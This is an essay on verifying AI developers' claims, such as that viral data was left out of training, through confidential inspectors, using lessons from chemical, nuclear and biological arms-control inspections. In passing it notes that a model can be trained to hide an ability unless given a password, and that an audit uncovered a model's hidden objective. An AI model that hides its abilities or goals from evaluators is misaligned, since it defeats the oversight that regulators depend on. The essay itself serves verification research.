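# Managed access to sensitive AI assets: verification by human inspectors bound to confidentiality

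## What is managed access, and what problem does it solve?

Managed access is an arrangement in which a state or company lets an agreed inspector examine secret material under restrictions. The inspector keeps what they see confidential and reports only a limited conclusion to those who need the assurance. According to *Managed Access*, by Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert, the term entered arms control with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, but the idea itself is an everyday one. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) includes it in a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs to each other.

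The inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is in question. The verifier is the state, regulator or public body that wants to know whether the inspected party has kept to a rule, and the inspector examines the evidence on the verifier's behalf. The separation between verifier and inspector matters because the evidence that would settle the question is often a secret whose disclosure would harm its owner, and the owner may be less willing to share it with the verifier than with anyone else.

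Suppose a company trains a model on biological data and says that it left out one dangerous class, the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect people. Developers do make such claims. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people), and that the makers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Such omissions can be useful. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, kept their general abilities but scored low on proxy tests of knowledge about biological threats. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask whether the company's claim is true. The proof is in the training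 data, which the company will not hand over, so someone from outside has to check the data without taking it away.

### What an AI developer has to protect

The training data are the text, images or biological sequences from which a model learns. A developer may have paid heavily to collect and clean them, they may contain personal information, and in the virus case the worry is that some of them are hazardous. The training code turns the data into a model, and the architecture is the plan for how the model's layers of calculation connect. Both are much smaller than the data, so although no visitor can memorise a petabyte of text, one who reads the code may well remember a technique that a rival's engineers had missed for a year.

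Weights are the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training, which Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, put at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars even for a system of middling significance. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most safeguards also become brittle once someone holds the weights. In their own experiment, they trained protein models without viral proteins, then trained them further on the missing proteins. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, about 80 dollars' worth of computing restored the lost performance.

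During training, a developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. Each checkpoint can be run as a model, and one saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests will not refuse them.

Evaluation results are the scores and transcripts from tests of what a model can do. A competitor can use them to find the model's weaknesses, and a transcript may contain the instructions that the test was meant to detect. The verifier may also need to keep its test questions secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself require such knowledge, and that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass the test.

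According to Harack, companies worry that competitors will get the insights behind their lead, and states worry that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Governments are also the thieves that a company is least equipped to stop. Harack and colleagues say the main technical barrier to a neutral data centre that would hold sensitive material for checking is a set of security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

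### Transparency against security

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It involves a tradeoff that political scientists have analyzed for weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the puzzle that states seldom agree to avoid arms races, even though arms races are expensive, both sides would gain from an agreement, and an inspected party can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

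Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that may watch it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the arming state stays closed, its rival still detects a failed attempt with probability τ, through spies and satellites. (A successful attempt becomes known at once.) A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

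*S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding the race, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight they put on the future. *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once armed, and *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

Inspections raise τ, which makes the left side larger, so they should make possible some deals that spying alone cannot support. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Openness therefore improves the watching state's prospects in a war and worsens those of the state it watches. If the shift is big enough, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness is both high enough for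 the watching state to verify compliance and low enough to keep the watched state safe.

Coe and Vaynman's most telling case is Iraq in the 1990s, which shows that refusing inspections is poor evidence of guilt. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, but on their account Saddam Hussein's government still blocked the most intrusive visits because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. As a result, the inspections never reassured anyone that the programmes had ended, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

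The tradeoff also explains why the United States and the Soviet Union haggled over the number of inspections under a nuclear test ban. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

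I think this model applies only partly to a company and its regulator, because a regulator is not usually the company's rival and can often compel what a foreign state can only request. The company fears that its secrets will pass from the regulator to a competitor or a foreign government. Harack and colleagues think that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would in most cases protect commercial secrets too, which seems right. They also say that the severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how much an inspection reveals beyond the point at issue. An inspection that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff, and managed access is an attempt to get close to that.

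### Why absence is hard to show

A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but proving that it has none is harder. Harack and colleagues find the same asymmetry throughout verification. The company in the virus example could show in a minute that it had trained on viral genomes by producing one file. To show that it had not, it would have to account for every file and persuade the inspector that there were no others.

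Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish between checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. Statistical methods give an outsider some help with the second check if the outsider already suspects that a particular document was used. Without such a document to test for, the check is very difficult.

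Inspectors can narrow the gap. Harack and colleagues describe inspections that start from the inspected party's declarations, along with a separate search for omissions and inconsistencies. They also recommend counting a company's computing hardware, which is finite. The more of its running time the declared work accounts for, the less is left for an undeclared training run.

The parties must first agree on which data should be absent. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested classes of viral protein, from all viruses and their close molecular relatives down to influenza A alone. A company that removed only the narrowest class could truthfully say it had excluded a dangerous virus, while still training on others. The parties must also agree on which stages of training the exclusion covers, since a developer can leave viral data out of the main run and add it afterwards at the modest cost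 given above.

Somebody has to look at the training data, because tests of the finished model can fail to reveal what it was trained on. Harack and colleagues suggest that if developers may not train on certain material, later tests can look for abilities that a model could only have learned from it. The protein experiments show how uneven such a test would be. Maiwald and colleagues had their models predict how mutations change a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, leaving all viruses out of the training data lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, but by only 0.018 for orthomyxoviruses, the family that includes influenza. An examiner who tested only on influenza would have seen almost no difference between a model trained on viruses and one that was not. A developer can also train a model to hide an ability from anyone without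 a password.

### Restricted access, a duty of confidence and a limited report

Under managed access, the inspected party enables the inspector to gather the information necessary and sufficient to show compliance, and protects the rest. The inspected party alone decides what counts as sensitive. This working definition comes from *A Systematic Approach for Implementing Managed Access at Sensitive Nuclear Facilities*, which Baldwin wrote at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory.

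Its restrictions can be simple. The American rules for visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency, published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, allow hosts to remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment. If the inspectors then cannot do their work, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to offer another way. For the virus claim, the inspector might have to search the training data on the company's own machine, in a room with no outside connection. Daley rejects "trust the inspector" as a security architecture, and without restrictions the company would depend entirely on one person's discretion.

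Even with restrictions on access, inspectors notice more than they came to see, and, as Harack and colleagues remark, a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. Inspectors therefore also have a duty of confidence, which covers whatever they learn despite the restrictions. If an inspector were free to join a rival next month and describe the training code, the company would keep narrowing access until there was nothing useful left to see.

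The inspector's report must also be limited, and the parties agree on its form beforehand. An inspector free to report anything could pass the secrets to the verifier, but the regulator must still learn what the inspection found. The inspector might report only that they found the class of data, did not find it, or could not tell. Harack and colleagues imagine a strict version in which the inspector sends out a single yes or no for each judgment.

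The hard part of managed access is choosing restrictions that still let inspectors answer their question. Baldwin describes an imaginary plant that extracts a medical isotope from irradiated uranium and whose chemistry is a trade secret. Under what he calls maximum access, the operator shrouds the secret equipment and lets inspectors look at everything else. Production stops for the visit, and the inspectors still cannot rule out that the plant is extracting plutonium. Under focussed access, cameras monitor the openings of the sealed chambers and an instrument checks what comes out. Without seeing the chemistry, the inspectors learn that no plutonium or enriched uranium is leaving.

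The AI company faces the same choice. It could open its data store and black out the proprietary collections, but a suspicious inspector would expect to find the viruses there. Or it could let the inspector run an agreed search across every file that the training run read, and show only the matches. The second option is clearly better, but Baldwin concedes that the inspected party picks the evidence and the inspector may not accept it as enough. He recommends rehearsals and early discussion with the inspectors, with extra measures as a last resort.

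### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Public disclosure reaches everyone, so it must leave out secrets. California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues judge these summaries extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone.

Testing a model through its ordinary interface means sending it questions and reading the answers, without seeing how the model produces them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective in a model, while a team limited to the interface did not. In the paper's own experiments on measuring unfairness between groups, however, more queries and more computing helped the auditor more than deeper access to the model did.

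Automated checks, such as confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs, replace the inspector with a calculation and reveal only its result. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built one such check, a tamper-evident record of a training run that a verifier can query to learn whether the developer used a given sample. They tested it on models of up to about 2 billion weights, where it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. It would suit the virus claim well, but it protects against a developer who falsely claims to have left out a sample only if the verifier also has the training data.

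## How does managed access work in arms control, and what did trials show?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has some of the most detailed rules for managed access of any treaty. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and most of their visits to chemical plants are routine checks on sites that a government has declared. A member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection at short notice. This can take inspectors to undeclared sites, such as an air base or a weapons laboratory, where they are likely to come across secrets unrelated to chemicals.

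### From the accusation to the gate

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating the treaty can begin by asking it for an explanation. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the suspected state ten days to respond. A member that finds the explanation inadequate can take the matter to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states. It can also skip these steps and request an inspection of any place the other state controls, and that state has no right to refuse.

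The request must name the rule that the accuser thinks the other state has broken and give the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused state may vote. At least 31 governments would have to object, so even a fairly weak case would probably go ahead.

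The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of its verification annex, sets rules for inspecting a state that another state has accused of breaking the treaty. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No inspector may be a citizen of the inspected state or the accuser. The accuser may send an observer, who can advise the inspectors and stay in touch with an embassy but sees only what the inspected state allows. The inspected state may turn the observer away, and the final report will then record the refusal.

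The next step is to settle the perimeter. The perimeter the accuser requests must run at least ten metres outside any building or security fence. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose another, which must enclose the whole requested area. It must bring the inspectors to its proposed perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors get there, the state's perimeter becomes final.

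Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that critics had attacked an Australian, British, Japanese and American proposal because it gave the inspected state the last word on the perimeter. The finished treaty makes the same concession, but it limits inspectors less than it seems to. Wherever the outer line runs, the state must provide access inside the accuser's original boundary within 108 hours of the team's landing.

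Four and a half days is long enough to move things off the site, so within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must start logging the vehicles that leave. When the inspectors reach the boundary, they take over the monitoring, film the exits, check outgoing vehicles on managed access terms, and collect air, soil and wipe samples from a band 50 metres wide. They may not search people or the private cars in which people leave. This monitoring might well stop a lorry full of chemical drums, but it would not stop someone from carrying out a copy of a model's weights on a drive in their jacket, or an engineer from deleting a dataset on the first evening.

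### What the inspected state may hide, and what it then owes

Before the inspectors go in, site staff give them a scale map and a briefing, and may point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the inspected state to allow as much access as its constitution permits, with regard to property rights and searches. It may also protect national security, though not as a cover for a violation. In particular, it may:

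- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
- have the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of what is inside a sensitive building, and show them only those (random selective access);
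- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

A full chemical analysis of a sample might reveal a company's recipe. Unlike shrouding, restricting the analysis to listed chemicals lets inspectors learn whether each one is present without learning what else is in the mixture. Under random selective access, a state hiding something in one of fifty bunkers cannot know whether inspectors will pick that bunker, and the more bunkers they may open, the more likely they are to find it.

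An inspected state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift a corner of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the concern by other means.

"Every reasonable effort" is a weak requirement, and inspectors can't force their way in. But their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far that let them do their job, so a state that refuses to show something can't hide the refusal.

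Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods, document only facts relevant to the suspicion, and keep no material that turns out to be irrelevant. They have 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. The state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and may ask for the removal of confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to remove it. The general report goes to every member, while the detailed evidence stays at the OPCW in an appendix. Under Article IX, the Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. It may make an abuser bear some of the cost.

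The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers what inspectors take away from a site, both in memory and in files. A state can make information confidential by designating it so. Inspectors may not record anything they notice by accident that has no bearing on compliance. Plans and photographs that they need only for one site can be kept locked up there, and within the OPCW only people who need a document may see it. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for the period of employment and five years afterwards. The director-general investigates alleged leaks, punishes staff who break the rules and can waive their legal immunity in serious cases. The organisation itself accepts no liability for what staff disclose, so a company whose process reached a competitor through an inspector would get no compensation from the OPCW.

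Greco drew from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the lesson that secrecy can also go too far. By 1991 the agency had a good record of keeping confidences, but critics were pressing it to tell the public more.

### Nuclear treaties

The IAEA adopted its own provision for managed access later, in the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widened its inspectors' rights after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Under Article 7, a state may ask for restrictions to withhold information that would help others build a bomb, to meet safety and physical security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It may say in advance where it will want them. But the restrictions may not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This test is stricter than the chemical treaty's, which mostly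 requires the inspected state to try hard, and it is probably the better model for anyone drafting a new agreement.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, but the inspected state may declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. It may also shroud equipment and limit radiation measurements and samples to those relevant to the inspection. The inspectors must still be able to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and collect any facts that help to identify who set it off. They may not need to enter every building, because an underground explosion can leave aftershocks and radioactive gas well beyond the shaft. An inspection can begin only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council vote for it, whereas a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless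 its own council stops it. The treaty has never come into force, so its inspectors have only carried out practice inspections.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government's own inspectors checked the other side, with no neutral inspectorate. Greco describes the resulting precautions. The treaty provided for six kinds of on-site inspection, but none at undeclared sites. The United States refused to open missile factories to inspectors, who could only monitor the gates. The inspected side could examine the inspectors' instruments on arrival and impound any that did not suit the treaty's purposes, and only its own staff could operate the measuring devices. If the inspected side covered an object, it had to show that the object was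 not a banned missile, for example by removing part of the cover or having the object measured or weighed.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a duty of secrecy that continued after their assignment ended, but their own government could release them from it. The duty protected the inspected side's information from third countries but not from the rival. Even so, the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

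Missiles are large, which made it easier to set rules for access. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, escorts could refuse to open any container less than two metres in any dimension, because the tanks and aircraft that the treaty limited would not fit inside. Negotiators can write such a rule when they know the size of the object they are restricting, and it prevents many disputes between the two sides.

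### Britain inspects itself

While diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, Britain tested challenge inspections on its own sites. According to Hansard (1990), the British parliamentary record, defence minister Archie Hamilton said his ministry had completed six practice inspections at government facilities in two years. The ministry wanted to learn whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites, and to find lessons for the negotiators. Britain gave them the results in July 1990 in its *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

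Greco describes four trials of random selective access at military facilities. Britain concluded from them that inspectors could work effectively even at places that store nuclear weapons, and that the hosts could still prevent the disclosure of confidential information. This finding mattered politically because some American officials were then having second thoughts about inspections that no state could refuse, and some developing countries objected to intrusive visits on grounds of national security.

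*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) records how John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summed up the experience for 28 experts from eight countries. His first lesson was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided that the staff prepare it carefully. He advised hosts who do not know an answer to go and find it, since a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. He also advised them to be open wherever they have nothing to protect, because this builds goodwill for when they must refuse a request. But they should not be too helpful, because in some trials this made the inspectors suspect that they were being led. He advised inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and remember that their time is always running down.

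This is useful evidence that the hosts could keep their secrets. It does not show whether the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat, and measuring that was not among the aims that Hamilton gave. The British government also had an interest in showing that the method worked, since it was proposing it in Geneva. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States ran trials as well, but Tucker notes that all of them used teams of about ten people. The workshop's hypothetical inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex needed 30 people, and the planners could not find enough seats on commercial flights.

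### Taking apart a bomb that nobody may see

In the next trials, the British and Norwegian governments took on a harder question. Since 2007, their scientists have studied how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. They could not use a real warhead because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping other countries to make nuclear weapons and bars Norway from seeking such help.

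*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise involving two invented countries. "Torland", a nuclear power, declared its last ten bombs and invited "Luvania" to follow one of them through dismantlement. The real countries swapped roles, so Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania. The mock laboratory was in Norway, and a piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium core. A familiarisation visit took place in December 2008, and the main exercise followed in June 2009.

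Torland took away the inspectors' phones and watches, escorted them, covered sensitive equipment and issued numbered notepads, which its staff read before any page left the secure area. Its staff supplied the instruments and took the measurements while the Luvanians watched. The inspectors swept the rooms for radiation and sealed them. They put a dab of adhesive mixed with glitter on each seal and photographed the glitter's random pattern, which would be very hard to copy. Later they photographed it again and flicked between the two images on a screen so that any change would stand out.

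Luvania reported high confidence that the declared object had not been substituted during the process, and Torland was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Shrouded tools were a particular problem because the hosts needed them for the work, nobody could seal them, and a shroud might have hidden a container for stolen material. The inspectors also did not check the host's instruments for tampering. Norway and the United Kingdom list these weaknesses and remark that "confidence" needs some form of measurement. Luvania's high confidence was the opinion of participants whose colleagues had spent about two years designing the exercise together.

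In December 2010 the planners ran a less comfortable exercise. This time Britain was the host, at a low-security building on a site of its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the inspectors were Norwegians with experience of chemical and nuclear inspections. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the planners told the host team to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

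The hosts refused to release maps or to describe how the weapon container was built. They allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors had thought "the facility" meant only the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors put on protective clothing, so changing used up much of the visit. Each side also lost sight of the seals at some point between choosing them and fixing them to the container.

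The inspectors met the formal objectives of the visit but had little confidence in what they had learned. They could not work out which routes someone might use to remove material, and they left without knowing how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantlement.

The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that a cooperative host raises confidence. This is surely true, although the comparison between the two exercises is loose. The earlier exercise followed an object for days after a preparatory visit, while the later one was only a preparatory visit, and the people on both sides were different. A more troubling problem is that even an honest host can leave the gaps in what inspectors see that a cheat would want, as Torland did in 2010 when it was hiding no violation and was only being careful.

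Looking back in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, Norway and the United Kingdom (2015) recommend several visits, long preparation and procedures settled in advance. They doubt that ad hoc visits would be very useful, since a cautious host would restrict them heavily. This is in tension with the British optimism of 1990, because a challenge inspection is about as ad hoc as a visit can be. Part of the difference is probably that a chemical inspector can check whether a listed substance is present, and a sample may be enough to tell, whereas the Luvanians had to keep track of an object they were not allowed to see.

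### The green light and the red light

The surest way to confirm that a container holds plutonium is to measure the gamma rays coming from it, because each radioactive material emits them at characteristic energies. But the gamma-ray spectrum also reveals the exact mixture of plutonium isotopes, which a nuclear power may regard as secret. Sharing such details of a warhead could also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if the two sides trust each other. A secrecy agreement doesn't solve this problem, because the law forbids the inspector to have the information.

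An information barrier puts a machine between the measurement and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only the result. In the version that Norway and the United Kingdom built, a germanium detector records the gamma rays and an electronic unit compares them with an agreed criterion. The unit shows a green light if the declared material is present and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the data. The inspectors used it four times in the 2009 exercise, and each time it showed green.

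The host worries that the box might store or transmit the spectrum, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to show green. The two countries therefore jointly designed the box from cheap, standard, modular parts, and each built one. An inspector can ask for a replacement module and take the original away to examine. Even after a measurement, inspectors could check every module except the one that processed the data. The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to verify.

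The 2009 prototypes could recognise only cobalt. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the later version tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material. They tried it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They say that it works in a laboratory but remains a research tool, and that results from an unknown object in a working weapons plant would be hard to interpret. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had faced similar problems between 1996 and 2002 in their Trilateral Initiative, which studied how the agency could verify weapons material in secret forms.

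An indicator light cannot solve the initialization problem, which is how to confirm that an object is a real weapon when it first arrives for inspection. The inspectors could follow the object from the first container to the last, but they could not confirm that it had arrived as an Odin bomb, as Torland called its weapon. Detecting weapons-grade plutonium was not enough, because a container could hold the plutonium without a warhead. Documents about the weapon's history helped a little. An inspector who searches a company's training data would have the same difficulty, since a clean search reveals nothing about the model unless the files searched are the ones that trained it.

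### The inspection that nobody requests

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. When Tucker wrote in 2002, the treaty had been in force for more than five years. By then, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. No state requested an inspection in the following two decades either, even over Syria's use of chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013.

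Tucker names several deterrents to requesting an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the other side may retaliate with one of its own. The accuser must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which can expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line. Tucker thought that inspectors would seldom find filled munitions and might at best uncover a pattern of anomalies, and that a badly run inspection could damage the whole treaty. A government that is nearly sure of its case may well prefer to keep making the accusation rather than request an inspection.

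The lack of requests need not mean that the treaty has failed. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023), the OPCW has successfully handled a range of cases in which members fell short of their obligations, using informal clarifications, technical assistance missions and Council decisions that set specific targets. These methods may work partly because everyone knows that a challenge inspection is possible. It is equally possible that the threat has faded, as some officials already feared in 2002, and we cannot tell from the record which is true. The record does show that the most carefully written managed access procedure in arms control has never been tested against a real opponent. It also suggests that a system in which someone must first make an accusation will produce few inspections, and that routine visits are safer to rely on.

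### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not assign anyone to check compliance. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. One draft had an article and an annex on confidentiality, which would have required a new organisation to work in the least intrusive manner it could and request only the information it needed. In July 2001 the United States rejected the chairman's compromise text, and the talks ended without an agreement.

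American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and that it would endanger biodefence research and commercial secrets. Cheating would be hard to detect because a factory that grows bacteria for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one that grows them for a weapon. A weapons programme can also start from a single vial, and its staff can sterilise the tanks before a visitor arrives. Inspectors would often find equipment with two possible uses and be unable to tell which one the owner intended.

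The second objection was the drug and biotechnology industry's main fear. The industry's secrets include the organisms themselves, as well as growing conditions and purification methods that a trained visitor might work out from the equipment. A chemical sample may reveal what a company makes, but a biological sample may contain living cells of the production strain, and a competitor who obtained a few could grow more. A production strain resembles a model's weights in this respect. Companies also worried about their reputations, since a vaccine maker suspected of making weapons might not recover even if the inspectors cleared it.

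Defenders of the protocol replied that managed access was designed for this situation. The host would control what visitors saw, and on routine visits the draft allowed sampling only with the host's consent. Trial inspections at vaccine and pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s had given some evidence that companies could protect their secrets. Drug companies already admitted government inspectors who examined their processes closely, though the companies could answer that those inspectors were not foreigners and worked under national law. The defenders could also point to the chemical industry. Greco recounts that its Western associations had backed the chemical treaty in principle, met regularly with the negotiators and pressed them to protect company secrets.

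These replies address the fear of losing secrets fairly well, but they hardly address the doubt that inspectors would detect violations. They make that doubt worse, because every restriction that reassured a company also gave a violator a way to hide evidence. The critics' complaints that inspectors would see too much and learn too little were consistent, because evidence of a biological violation looks so much like ordinary business that an inspector may have to see nearly everything to learn anything.

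The American government did not object to inspection as such, though by January 2002 it had never requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. That month, six months after the government rejected the protocol, its senior arms control official, John Bolton, told diplomats in Geneva that such inspections were a flexible and indispensable tool, Tucker reports.

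## Can inspectors and their institutions be trusted to keep secrets?

The drug companies that feared biological inspections were worried about what visitors would do with the things they learned. Once an inspector has seen a secret, the inspected party depends on that person's discretion and on the security of the office they go back to. It has to assume that:

- the inspector will not leak what they saw, or take it to a rival in their next job;
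- the inspector's employer will not pass the findings to anyone outside the agreement;
- nobody will break into the employer's computers.

The verifier never sees the evidence, so it takes a different risk. It has to assume that:

- the inspector is not secretly serving the inspected party or anyone else;
- the inspected party has not deceived the inspector.

Inspectorates have seen every one of these assumptions fail or come close to failing.

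### The examiner who joined Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sends examiners into large banks, where they read internal documents that they are not allowed to disclose. One examiner, Rohit Bansal, left in 2014 for the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which advised a bank he had examined. Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him confidential supervisory documents, and Bansal shared some of them with his new team. Goldman staff noticed this and reported it.

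Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman dismissed Bansal and paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve $36.3 million in 2016.

The New York Fed's cooling-off rule barred Bansal for a time from taking pay from the bank he had examined, but not from joining a firm that advised the bank. An AI inspector who promised not to work for a rival developer could likewise join an investor or a chip designer that deals with all the developers. A broader ban would be harder to impose. California, where several of the leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a long cooling-off period might need a new law.

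A cooling-off period also does not restrict colleagues who stay in their jobs, as Gross did. The safeguard against someone in his position is a need-to-know limit, which lets staff open only the files their current work requires.

### Iran and the right to reject inspectors

An inspected party can also refuse inspectors it distrusts. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA lets it withdraw its acceptance of named inspectors, and in September 2023 it removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the agency's head, Grossi (2023), conceded that the agreement formally permitted this but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. The removed inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. Dawn (2023) reported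 a Vienna diplomat's statement that Iran had rejected every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

Refusing an inspector because of nationality can be reasonable, and the Chemical Weapons Convention itself bars the accusing state's citizens from a challenge inspection. But few countries enrich uranium, so a state that rejects a handful of nationalities can deprive the International Atomic Energy Agency of much of its expertise. AI has a similar problem, because most people who can follow a frontier developer's training code have worked for one of a few companies or might want to. A company with an unlimited right of refusal could reject the inspectors most likely to find something and claim to be protecting its secrets. Allowing a fixed number of refusals, with an equally qualified replacement for each rejected inspector, would keep most of the protection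 and weaken inspections much less.

In 2025 Iran rejected two more inspectors over documents they had taken from the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they inspected the plant on 14 May and then took to Vienna some pages of a design questionnaire that should have stayed in the agency's working space on site. The pages described part of the plant's interior. The agency returned them on 26 May, wrote to Iran the next day and expressed regret. It maintains that the pages held nothing that compromised the plant's security and that nobody breached confidentiality.

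Iran objected in a letter of 14 August, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, including Fordow. The agency's account does not connect the pages with the bombing, but the bombing could explain why a description of the building seemed more sensitive in August than in May. The agency was also judging the conduct of its own staff, so Iran had little reason to accept its verdict. An agreement on AI inspections would do well to have a separate body settle such disputes.

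Iran has made much more serious charges on much weaker evidence. In June 2025, three days before the bombing began, TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reported an Iranian intelligence source's claim that the agency had secretly given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran published some documents that it said it had taken from Israel. They were mainly personal correspondence by Israel's envoy to the agency, and Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* noted that they did not appear to deal directly with Grossi.

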